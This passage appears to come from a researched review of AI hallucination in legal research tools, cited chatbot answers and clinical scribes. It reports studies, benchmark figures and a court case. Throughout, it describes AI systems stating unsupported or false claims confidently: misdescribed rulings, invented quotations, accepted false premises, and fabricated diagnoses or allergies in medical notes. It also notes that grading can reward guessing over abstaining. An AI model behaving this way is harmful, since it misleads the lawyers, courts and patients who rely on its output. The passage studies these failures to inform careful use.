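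The retriever can fetch the wrong passage. When Magesh and colleagues asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term with similar wording. Sometimes finding the right passage requires legal analysis before the search starts. One bar exam question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the issue was negligence.

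A passage can also be on the right subject but out of date. A judgment stays in the database after a higher court overrules it, and its text still matches the question. Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test as the current standard for abortion restrictions, although the US Supreme Court had abandoned that test in 2022. The case it cited was real and still valid, but the answer relied on that case's description of the old law. In another answer, Lexis+ AI presented the rule from a case called *Arturo D.* as good law and cited the decision that overruled it. A retriever can easily cause this mistake because a court that rejects a rule has to describe it.

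Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote the answer first and then added citations, leaving out any case that Westlaw marks as bad law. If so, users lost the best clue that the statement was wrong.

Even when the law a tool cites is current, it may come from the wrong court or statute. Lexis+ AI answered a question about a bankruptcy deadline with a case about deadlines in the tax court. Westlaw's tool wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

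The model can misread a document even when the retriever finds the right one. Judgments contain many statements that the court does not endorse, such as the losing side's arguments and the reasoning of a lower court. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in what they made in the online game Second Life, but the cited passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. The tool also stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided in *Robers v. United States*.

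Finally, a question can contain a false premise. Magesh and colleagues asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the decision that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States. She had joined the majority, but the tool did not correct the premise and added more false information about the case. They also asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned a real but obscure opinion by another judge, with a genuine citation.

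### The 2024 tests

Magesh and colleagues wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before the tests, so that they could not select questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy depended on the jurisdiction or on changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts such as the author of an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The team tested GPT-4 without retrieval, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May.

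They graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained any false statement, or if it cited a source that did not support the claim or did not apply to the question, so the rates count each answer once, however many errors it contained. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. An additional grader regraded 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85% of them, so a fair number of individual grades are debatable.

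| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The fairest comparison is probably with Westlaw's tool, which appeared to run on GPT-4 and hallucinated on 33%. Even this comparison may overstate the benefit of retrieval, because GPT-4 was prompted not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discourages it from declining to answer.

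Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate largely because it often gave no usable answer. It searched only Thomson Reuters's practical guides for lawyers, not cases and statutes. When it answered directly, it hallucinated about as often as GPT-4 and more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI, according to the first version of the results, quoted in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024).

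Westlaw's error rate was higher than that of Lexis+ AI partly because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words against 219, which left more room for an error. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's and its errors per word had stayed the same, its error rate would have been roughly 26%. By this rough calculation, length explains about half of the difference.

The tools also failed for different reasons. Users can see which documents each tool retrieved. In the preprint of the same article, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compared those documents with the answers to judge what had contributed to each hallucination. Some hallucinations had several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

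| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Authority that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, whose tool often found relevant documents and then misdescribed them.

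### The vendors' objections

Thomson Reuters first objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. The version of the study released in May 2024 covered only one of the company's tools, Ask Practical Law AI. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) quoted the company as saying that legal research in primary sources was "not its intended use". Greg Lambert, who runs knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, asked Westlaw's tool the Ginsburg question and got a correct answer. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to that tool. The company then granted access, and LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the Westlaw product hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI.

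Thomson Reuters also objected that the questions were unrepresentative and included "question types we very rarely or never see". Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) reports the company's own figure, an accuracy of about 90% on the way customers use the tool. Magesh and colleagues accept that their rates do not estimate how often lawyers meet hallucinations in daily work. They chose hard questions because research tools matter most for those, and because they wanted to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the advertising suggested. Both figures could be right, since a tool can do well on routine questions and badly on disputed ones. But only the vendors know what customers ask, and nobody outside the company can check the 90% figure, which would still leave about one answer in ten inaccurate.

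LexisNexis objected to the definition. Its product chief, Jeff Pfeifer, said that the researchers had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination" and that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate. He said the advertised promise concerned *linked* citations, which a user can click and read. Magesh and colleagues reply that, by this standard, a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question and still be "hallucination-free". Their definition is more useful to a lawyer, who needs the case to support the argument, but it means that their 17% is not a rate of invented cases.

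Pfeifer also said that an upgrade in late April 2024 had fixed many of the problems, and Magesh and colleagues agree that their results do not cover that version. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that LexisNexis's Protégé and the current CoCounsel from Thomson Reuters both appeared in 2025, after the tests. The 17% and 33% error rates therefore apply to earlier versions, not to what these companies sell today.

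### Eight systems, claim by claim

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) examined systems whose parts they could identify. They paired two retrievers, BM25 and the embedding-based E5, with four models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, and two smaller models that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. They tested these systems on 317 question-answer pairs from an existing benchmark that legal experts had validated. Of these pairs, 149 are in English and concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and 168 are in French and concern Luxembourg's civil code.

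The evaluation splits each answer into separate factual claims. A claim counts as hallucinated if the evidence contradicts it or does not support it. In the table, "strict" means the share of answers with at least one contradicted claim.

| System | GDPR: claims per answer | GDPR: claim-level | GDPR: answer-level | GDPR: strict | Civil code: claim-level | Civil code: answer-level | Civil code: strict |
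|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 45.8% | 24.4% |
| BM25 + Mixtral | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 20.8% | 16.4% | 41.1% | 27.9% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 14.7% | 4.1% | 15.5% | 20.8% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 10.7% | 1.2% | 8.3% | 16.6% |
| E5 + Llama | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 32.1% | 27.9% |
| E5 + Mixtral | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 10.7% | 4.7% | 13.7% | 20.2% |
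| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 11.4% | 3.3% | 9.5% | 14.8% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 22.0% | 20.8% |

GPT-5 with the BM25 retriever did best overall. Llama did worst. On each text, nearly half of its answers contained a hallucination when it used the retriever that gave it worse results. The newer retriever was not reliably better than BM25. With GPT-5, it more than doubled the share of answers about the civil code that contained a hallucination.

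The strict rates, which count only contradicted claims, run from 0.9% to 3.5% at the claim level on the GDPR and from 4.4% to 8.8% on the civil code. Contradicted claims should be a subset of all hallucinated claims, yet several strict rates are higher than the ordinary ones. For the best system on the civil code, the strict answer-level rate is twice the ordinary rate. The two measures must therefore rest on different comparisons or contain errors, and the strict rates are too uncertain to show how many of the hallucinations were outright false.

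### When the whole answer has to be right

The claim-level rates look reassuring until they are turned into answers. BM25 with GPT-5 hallucinated on 1.5% of GDPR claims and made about 18 claims per answer. If each claim went wrong independently, the share of answers with at least one hallucination would be

1 − 0.985^18 ≈ 24%.

Hallucinations appeared in 30 of the 149 answers (20.1%). This share is lower than it would be if hallucinations occurred independently, because they cluster. The 30 answers contained 51 hallucinated claims, and half of those answers had more than one. Clustering was much stronger in BM25 with Llama, the weakest system on the civil code. If its hallucinations were independent, about 70% of its answers would contain at least one, but the observed rate was 45.8%.

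The answer-level rate depends on how many claims an answer makes as well as how accurate they are. On the GDPR, E5 with GPT-4 had twice the claim-level rate of the best system but the same answer-level rate, because its answers made only about 7 claims. A developer could lower the answer-level rate just by making a system say less, but its answers might then omit more.

A single claim from the best system has a one or two in a hundred chance of being hallucinated, but a lawyer who sends a client a whole answer of 18 claims has a one in five chance of passing on at least one hallucination. The lawyer can't tell from the answer which claims are wrong, so has to check all 18, and will check about 50 claims for every hallucination found. This encourages automation bias, because almost every check confirms the answer. To bring the risk for an 18-claim answer down to 1%, the system could hallucinate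 on only about one claim in 1,800, assuming errors are independent.

### False premises and expert-written questions

To test whether their results generalized, Das and colleagues had a legal expert write 142 new questions, half on the GDPR and half on the civil code, and ran six of the systems on them, leaving out Mixtral. They conclude that the main trends carried over, and GPT-based systems did generally hallucinate less than Llama-based ones. But BM25 with GPT-5, the best system on the original benchmark, hallucinated in 33.8% of its answers on the civil code, up from 8.3% and level with one of the Llama systems. E5 with GPT-4 had the lowest rates on the new questions, 4.2% on the GDPR and 8.5% on the civil code.

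False premises account for part of this. The benchmark had only 13 questions with false premises, such as how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it doesn't. BM25 with GPT-5 hallucinated on none of the 13, while BM25 with Mixtral hallucinated on all five about the civil code. On the expert's false-premise questions, BM25 with GPT-5 hallucinated in 30.8% of answers about the GDPR and 32.3% about the civil code. It probably did better on the benchmark by luck or because the false premises there were easier to spot.

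On the GDPR, all six systems did worse on the expert's false-premise questions than on general ones. On the civil code, only four did, and for GPT-5 with BM25 the difference was tiny. In the 2024 tests of commercial tools, by contrast, accuracy was highest on false-premise questions. But those tests had only 22 such questions, some with absurd premises, such as a pedestrian charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached a solar panel. The graders also accepted a reply that no relevant sources existed. False premises seem to be harder for these systems when they sound plausible, and those are the ones a real client is likely to believe.

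### Questions from experts and from citizens

The benchmark also groups its questions by who is likely to ask them. Das and colleagues write that legal experts' questions generally led to fewer hallucinations than those of civil officers or citizens. But in their own figures, citizens' questions had a lower answer-level hallucination rate than experts' questions in 12 of 16 comparisons, which covered eight systems on two texts. With BM25 and GPT-5, the rate on the civil code was 2.9% for citizens and 11.7% for experts, and on the GDPR it was 0% and 23.1%.

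There were large exceptions, though, when BM25 supplied the passages for the civil code. Llama's rate was 80.0% on citizens' questions and 26.2% on experts', and Mixtral's was 71.4% and 20.4%. BM25 finds passages by shared words, so everyday phrasing may have led it to poor passages, which GPT-5 handled better than the small models did. There were only 55 citizens' questions in all, so none of these differences is precise.

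These questions are also much tidier than what people without lawyers write. A typical one asks for the minimum age at which a child can consent to the processing of personal data. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) argues that legal benchmarks test models on questions that a lawyer has already cleaned up. People representing themselves often bury the important fact in a long story, leave it out, or start from a popular misconception about the law. Lou and Shin cite an experiment in which models silently filled in missing facts 41.1% of the time instead of asking for them. The low rates for citizens therefore show that good systems can answer simple, clear questions, but not that a tenant facing eviction can rely on them.

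GPT-5 was the newest model that Das and colleagues tested, and newer ones may do better. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as agents that could use legal search tools over several steps, and found at least one error in about 90% of runs. That figure isn't comparable with the 20% above, because the questions concern Chinese law and most were filtered for difficulty. Multiple-choice questions were kept only if six other models had failed on every attempt. The count also covers 27 kinds of error, including skipped reasoning steps. The study shows that newer models with search tools still make errors on hard legal questions, but not how often they do on ordinary ones.

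### United States v. Farris

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows how content-grounding failures from a professional product can reach a court. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug charges and was appealing the longer sentence he received for leading others in the crime. The federal appeals court noticed that his main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results", which refers to Westlaw's AI platform, CoCounsel.

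Farris's court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, admitted he had told a staff member to upload trial court documents to CoCounsel, which wrote a first draft. He then worked on the draft for six hours, and he prepared the reply brief the same way. Every authority in the passages the court questioned was real, but three quotations appeared in none of the cited sources, and the court could not find similar wording elsewhere.

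The main brief also misdescribed two earlier decisions. It said the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court did throw out the increase, but over a counting question unrelated to Farris. The brief quoted the decision as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although he had conceded that he had.

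The 2024 tests did not include CoCounsel. The court cites Magesh and colleagues only for the general point that lawyers must understand the risks of even trusted providers' products. The opinion also does not establish whether CoCounsel had retrieved *Washington* and *Anthony* before it described them, so it is unclear from the case which step failed.

The court held on 3 April 2026 that lawyers' duty to verify citations and legal claims applies "no matter the tools attorneys use", and that citing real cases did not excuse Howe. It also found that he fell short of his obligations by leaving staff to supervise the AI's work. The ruling is stricter than the California ruling three months earlier, which spared a lawyer who had relied on Bloomberg Law. The judges gave Howe credit for his candour and for a 40-year career without discipline, but they denied him payment for the appeal, removed him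 from the case and referred him for possible discipline. Farris will get a new lawyer and new briefs, which will delay the decision on his sentence.

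## Cited answers in longer conversations

The tests of legal research tools graded one answer to one question. People who consult a general chatbot about the law or their health often ask follow-up questions, and the chatbot may search the open web instead of a publisher's own collection. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested general models under these conditions, requiring a citation for every factual claim and checking whether the cited source supported it. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average failure rate of about 30%.

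### How the grader checks a citation

The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues, and a language model wrote 50 more from past California bar exams. One asks whether a court should admit testimony that a mechanic accused of assault said the night before the crime that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. A model also wrote the exam-style medical questions, using published guidelines such as those of NICE, which issues treatment guidance for England's health service.

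The tested model answers the opening question. A second language model, playing the user, then reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question. It does this twice, so each conversation has three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources in the text.

A program built on GPT-5-mini then grades the answers. It extracts individual claims with their citations, searches for each source, and downloads web pages and PDFs in full. It then selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and compares them with the claim. An earlier grader called SAFE used only the short snippets from search results, so it could miss a supporting sentence deep inside a document.

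A claim counts as hallucinated if it has a reference failure or a content-grounding failure. A claim fails if its source supports only part of it, and even a true claim fails if it cites the wrong source. The grader once rejected a reference to a real physics article because the answer gave its last page as 644 instead of 645.

To check the grader, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours judging more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The grader matched their consensus on 97.0% of reference decisions and 87.9% of content decisions, while the students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. In a second check, a person reviewed 100 of the grader's decisions on legal claims and agreed 94% of the time on references and 86% on content. The reviewer saw the grader's decisions first, which may have raised the agreement. Fan and colleagues report no such check for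 medicine.

The grader accepted some unsupported claims and rejected some supported ones. In one legal answer, it accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that doesn't appear in the cited decision about the name "Fish-Fri". Errors on this scale make small differences between models unreliable, but they can't explain the gap between failure rates of 30% and 80%.

### With and without web search

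These rates are per claim, based on 100 conversations per field and up to five claims per answer. GPT-5.2-thinking is the version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that generates a chain of reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Legal, no search | Legal, search | Medical, no search | Medical, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 33.0% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 35.6% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
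| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | not tested | 85.9% | not tested |

Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because the grader couldn't open the links it returned.

Search cut Opus 4.5's medical hallucination rate by about two thirds. Without search, a model has to recall both what a guideline recommends and which guideline recommends it. It can be right about the treatment and still get the source wrong, so the 85.6% rate doesn't mean that most of the medical advice was wrong.

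On legal cases, search helped Opus 4.5 much less and did not help GPT-5.2-thinking, whose hallucination rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. That rise is too small to show that search did harm, because the model's rate without search also varied by several points with the amount of reasoning. It was 28.8% with less reasoning than the default and 25.7% with more.

Fan and colleagues do not explain why law differs from medicine. Models may have less to gain in law because later judgments and textbooks repeat what the leading cases decided. The grading may also contribute, because a legal citation has volume and page numbers that must all match, and a free online copy of a judgment may not show them. The grader rejected a correct citation to a Fifth Circuit decision because it found the decision online but couldn't confirm those numbers.

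If each claim had a 29.2% chance of failure, the rate for Opus 4.5 with search, and failures were independent, about 82% of medical answers with five claims would contain at least one failure. The share would be somewhat lower if failures cluster in the same answers.

### Why a working link proves little

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report reference failures and content failures separately. The two rates can't be added, because the grader also counts every claim with a failed reference as a content failure. Subtracting the reference failure rate from the content failure rate gives a rough estimate of the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them, shown in the last column.

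| Model | Reference failure | Content-grounding failure | Real source, claim not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | about 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | about 23% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | about 46% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | about 45% |

Search removed most of the reference failures for both models, but for GPT-5.2-thinking it barely changed the share of claims whose cited source was real but did not support them.

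A working link is therefore weak evidence for a claim, because nearly every citation now leads to the source it names. If a reader clicks on a citation from Opus 4.5 with search and finds that the source exists and is the one named, the chance that the claim fails drops only from about 30% to about 24%. For GPT-5.2-thinking with search, it drops from 52% to 48%. A reader who remembers the invented cases of 2023 may well take a real source as proof that the answer is sound.

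One of the failed claims concerned SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. A model wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced the benchmark. The paper is real and the citation was correct, but according to the paper, the answers should not change over time.

Fan and colleagues suggest that models do better on references than on content because websites and reference lists repeat a paper's title many times, while its detailed findings may appear only in the full text. Search doesn't fully solve this, because the tested models could find research papers but couldn't open PDF files from the links. Claude cited encyclopedic sources more often than GPT, which cited more research papers, and Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the gap. If so, part of Claude's advantage came from citing sources that are easier to read but that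 a doctor or a court might not accept as authority.

### Errors that return in later answers

On legal, medical and research questions, failure rates rose as the conversations went on. Each new answer depends on the whole conversation, including the model's own earlier mistakes. Fan and colleagues often found the same wrong citations repeated in later answers. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without the reasoning step gave 166 wrong references in its first answers and repeated 34 of them later (20%). Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

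Repeated citations can explain only part of the rise, since at least four fifths of the wrong references never reappeared. An answer can also build on an earlier false claim without citing the same source again, which this count would miss. The later questions may also have been harder, because the simulated user was told to ask specific follow-ups. Fan and colleagues could have separated these explanations by asking the same follow-up questions in fresh conversations, but they report no such comparison. On programming questions, the rate fell over the conversation, which they attribute to the task becoming narrower, for example from building a whole program to fixing one function.

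Someone who doubts a citation can ask about it in a new conversation, which removes the earlier mistakes from the prompt, but this is a much weaker check than reading the source.

### Obscure facts and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions to find out when models abstain. For art and research, they used the same question templates for real but obscure items and for invented ones. The real items included a paper on blood plasma donors, which had six citations, and the invented ones included a paper called "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials".

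Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones. The proposed explanation is that an invented title has no consistent trace in the training text, while an obscure real title has a faint one. That trace may be enough for a model to treat the paper as real, but not to determine its authors or year. A guess then has some chance of being right, and the usual grading rewards guessing. Fan and colleagues did not test this explanation directly because they couldn't see the training data.

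Given this result, a chatbot that passes a test with a made-up case or drug may still invent details about a real but little-cited appeal decision or rarely used medicine, which a professional is more likely to need help with.

Models abstained much more on these short questions than when they had to write long answers with citations. Reasoning doesn't reliably make a model more cautious. GPT-5.2-thinking abstained more than GPT-5.2 without reasoning, especially on obscure items, but DeepSeek's models abstained less with reasoning than without it.

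### What a hard test can show

HalluHard is deliberately difficult because models were already scoring close to the maximum on older tests. GPT-5-thinking with web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. On LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics, the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 models fell to about 1% without search. On HalluHard's medical questions, GPT-5-thinking without search failed on 83.8% of claims. Models do worse on HalluHard because of its topics and because they must name a source for each claim.

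HalluHard is better suited to comparing models under equal conditions and showing which errors remain after search than to estimating how often a patient or a lawyer's client would encounter hallucinations. Most people ask about better-known matters than those in the test, and few demand a citation for every statement. On the other hand, the test's questions are clear and complete, and Lou and Shin's work on self-represented litigants suggests that real questions often aren't. Its rates are probably most relevant to a specialist with an unusual case who wants a source for each point.

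### Newer models and the "hallucination rate"

The models in HalluHard date from August to December 2025. Within a family, the larger or newer model generally did better. For example, without search or the reasoning step, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of legal claims, compared with 52.8% for GPT-5.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a different test, which covers the models of late 2026. Its 6,000 questions span 42 topics in six fields, including health and law. The test measures what models can recall and whether they abstain when they can't. It doesn't check citations, so it can't detect content-grounding failures.

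The main AA-Omniscience score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. When the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) released the test in November 2025, the leading models scored slightly above zero. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67. The improvement is larger than the difference between these scores, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

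The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula excludes correct answers. The rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer, instead of a partial one or none, so it differs from the share of all answers that are wrong.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not answer correctly, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. The website Live in the Future divided 86 by 57 and concluded that the model gave about 1.5 false answers for every correct one. The correct figure is 37 divided by 57, or about 0.65 false answers for every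 correct one.

Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right. With a score of 67, it must get about 12% wrong, which works out to a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. A model that small presumably can answer few of the questions correctly and keeps its rate low by abstaining.

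The share of all questions answered wrongly can't be higher than the hallucination rate, so Gemini 4 Carbon answered at most 4% of the questions wrongly, a third of Fable's share. But it also gave fewer correct answers. Fable holds the top three scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Gemini can't have got more than about 68% right.

The choice between them depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a wrong answer lost nine points instead of one, Fable's score would be 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, worse than if it never answered. Fable might abstain more if the prompt stated that penalty, though the four older models that Kalai and colleagues tested did not abstain enough when their prompts stated the penalty.

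Developers publish their own results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. Such comparisons help track one company's models, but developers choose their own questions and definitions, so figures from different developers' system cards can't be compared.

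Artificial Analysis also runs a test closer to legal practice, with 120 private tasks from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms. The current version checks each finished document against the source documents for its task. A document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

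## Clinical notes and summaries written by AI

An AI scribe is a program that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinician's note. The doctor is supposed to read the draft, correct it and sign it. The scribe lets the doctor look at the patient instead of the keyboard, and *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from one cardiology clinic, reports that it saves about 30% of documentation time per visit. Unlike a court filing, a medical note has no opponent with a reason to look for its mistakes, and the people who rely on it later were usually not at the consultation.

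### From the consultation to the record

A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and a language model then turns the transcript into a note with headings such as history, examination and plan. Either step can introduce false information, and copying can spread it.

In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues found invented passages in transcripts made by Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Misheard words are another problem. At the cardiology clinic, the scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient was having no fun. A doctor will notice those errors, but it is harder to spot when one real drug replaces another. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a note in which the skin cream Cetraben became cetirizine, an antihistamine.

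AI scribes can also copy a human interpreter's mistakes into the clinical note. In the simulated visits of *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, one scribe copied 11 of 20 such mistakes and another copied 12. Of the 10 mistakes made in translating the patient's words, one scribe copied 8 and the other copied all 10.

The language model can make mistakes even with a perfect transcript. In one telephone consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the doctor said that an examination was impossible, yet the note has a physical examination section describing the rash. In another consultation, a doctor suggested a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the suggestion, but two products recorded the splint as treatment given.

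Once a note is in the record, clinicians copy from it. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 measurement of 54% to 78% duplication between successive hospital notes. A reader who sees the same allergy in five notes may think it is well established, even if all five entries were copied from one mistake.

*One note in three* reports an error that could easily affect treatment. In a simulated consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. If a doctor signed such a note for a real patient, the allergy would enter the record, and an emergency doctor who read it would have good reason to withhold aspirin, a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack.

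### Checking notes sentence by sentence

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest sentence-level check of such notes. The team works at Tortus, which sells an AI scribe. They gave GPT-4 transcripts of mock GP consultations, so their figures exclude speech recognition errors. They varied the prompt or the procedure across 18 experiments of 25 consultations each, producing 450 notes.

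Fifty doctors checked the notes, with two reviewing each one. The reviewers compared every sentence with the transcript and marked it as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. They also marked any clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

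| Error | Sentences checked | Errors found | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 (44%) |
| Omission | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 (16.7%) |

The two rates have different denominators, so comparing them directly understates how common omissions were. An average note had about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. This is true when comparing a single hallucination with a single omission, but major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

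Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations and negations made up 30%. Most of the negations contradicted something said in the consultation. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note that lists next steps for colleagues and the patient.

Changes to the prompt and procedure had large effects. These are the counts from four of the experiments, each covering 25 notes:

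| Experiment | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt (3) | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Structured prompt with more style rules (8) | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| List of facts extracted first (5) | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Fixed output format with style rules (11) | 2 | 0 | 54 |

The added rules required the model to include important symptoms the patient had denied, to record whether the patient had drug allergies, and to write "unknown" for a problem's status if nobody had mentioned it. Extracting a list of facts before writing the note made every kind of error more common, perhaps because the model lost the context of the conversation when it worked from a list. The fixed-format prompts needed several revisions, since the first version led to 61 major omissions.

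Each experiment had only 25 notes, so the fall from four major hallucinations to one could be chance. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the fall from 61 major omissions to none, but the team compared prompts on the same consultations, so the final prompt may work better on those than on new ones.

The overall hallucination rate of 1.47% averages results from good and bad prompts, so it does not describe any one system. The experiment that extracted facts first produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Another experiment deliberately started from a bad note to test whether a second pass by the model would repair it.

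### A hundred emergency visits in San Francisco

Hospitals also use language models to summarise notes that clinicians have already written. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 randomly chosen visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. For each visit, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 each wrote a discharge summary from the emergency doctor's note, and two trainee emergency doctors compared every summary with the note.

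| Summaries with at least one | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| Omission | 47% | 50% |
| Inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| No error of any kind | 33% | 10% |

Privacy software inflated the study's hallucination rate by removing identifying details from the notes. Of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations, 15 filled in the resulting gaps, which an ordinary hospital note would not have. But the model could have left the gaps blank, and filling one produced the most dangerous hallucination in the study, a summary that gave a patient with a migraine a diagnosis of vertigo, "likely due to a stroke". The next most common type, with 11 cases, was specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged, which may leave a patient waiting for an appointment that doesn't exist.

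Most of GPT-4's errors were minor. A senior emergency doctor scored their potential for harm from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.57. Hallucinations averaged 0.42 and omissions 0.67, whereas Asgari and colleagues found single hallucinations more dangerous than single omissions. Many of the San Francisco hallucinations were low-risk additions, such as standard advice to come back if symptoms got worse. Which kind of error is more dangerous therefore seems to depend on the task.

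### Audits of commercial scribes

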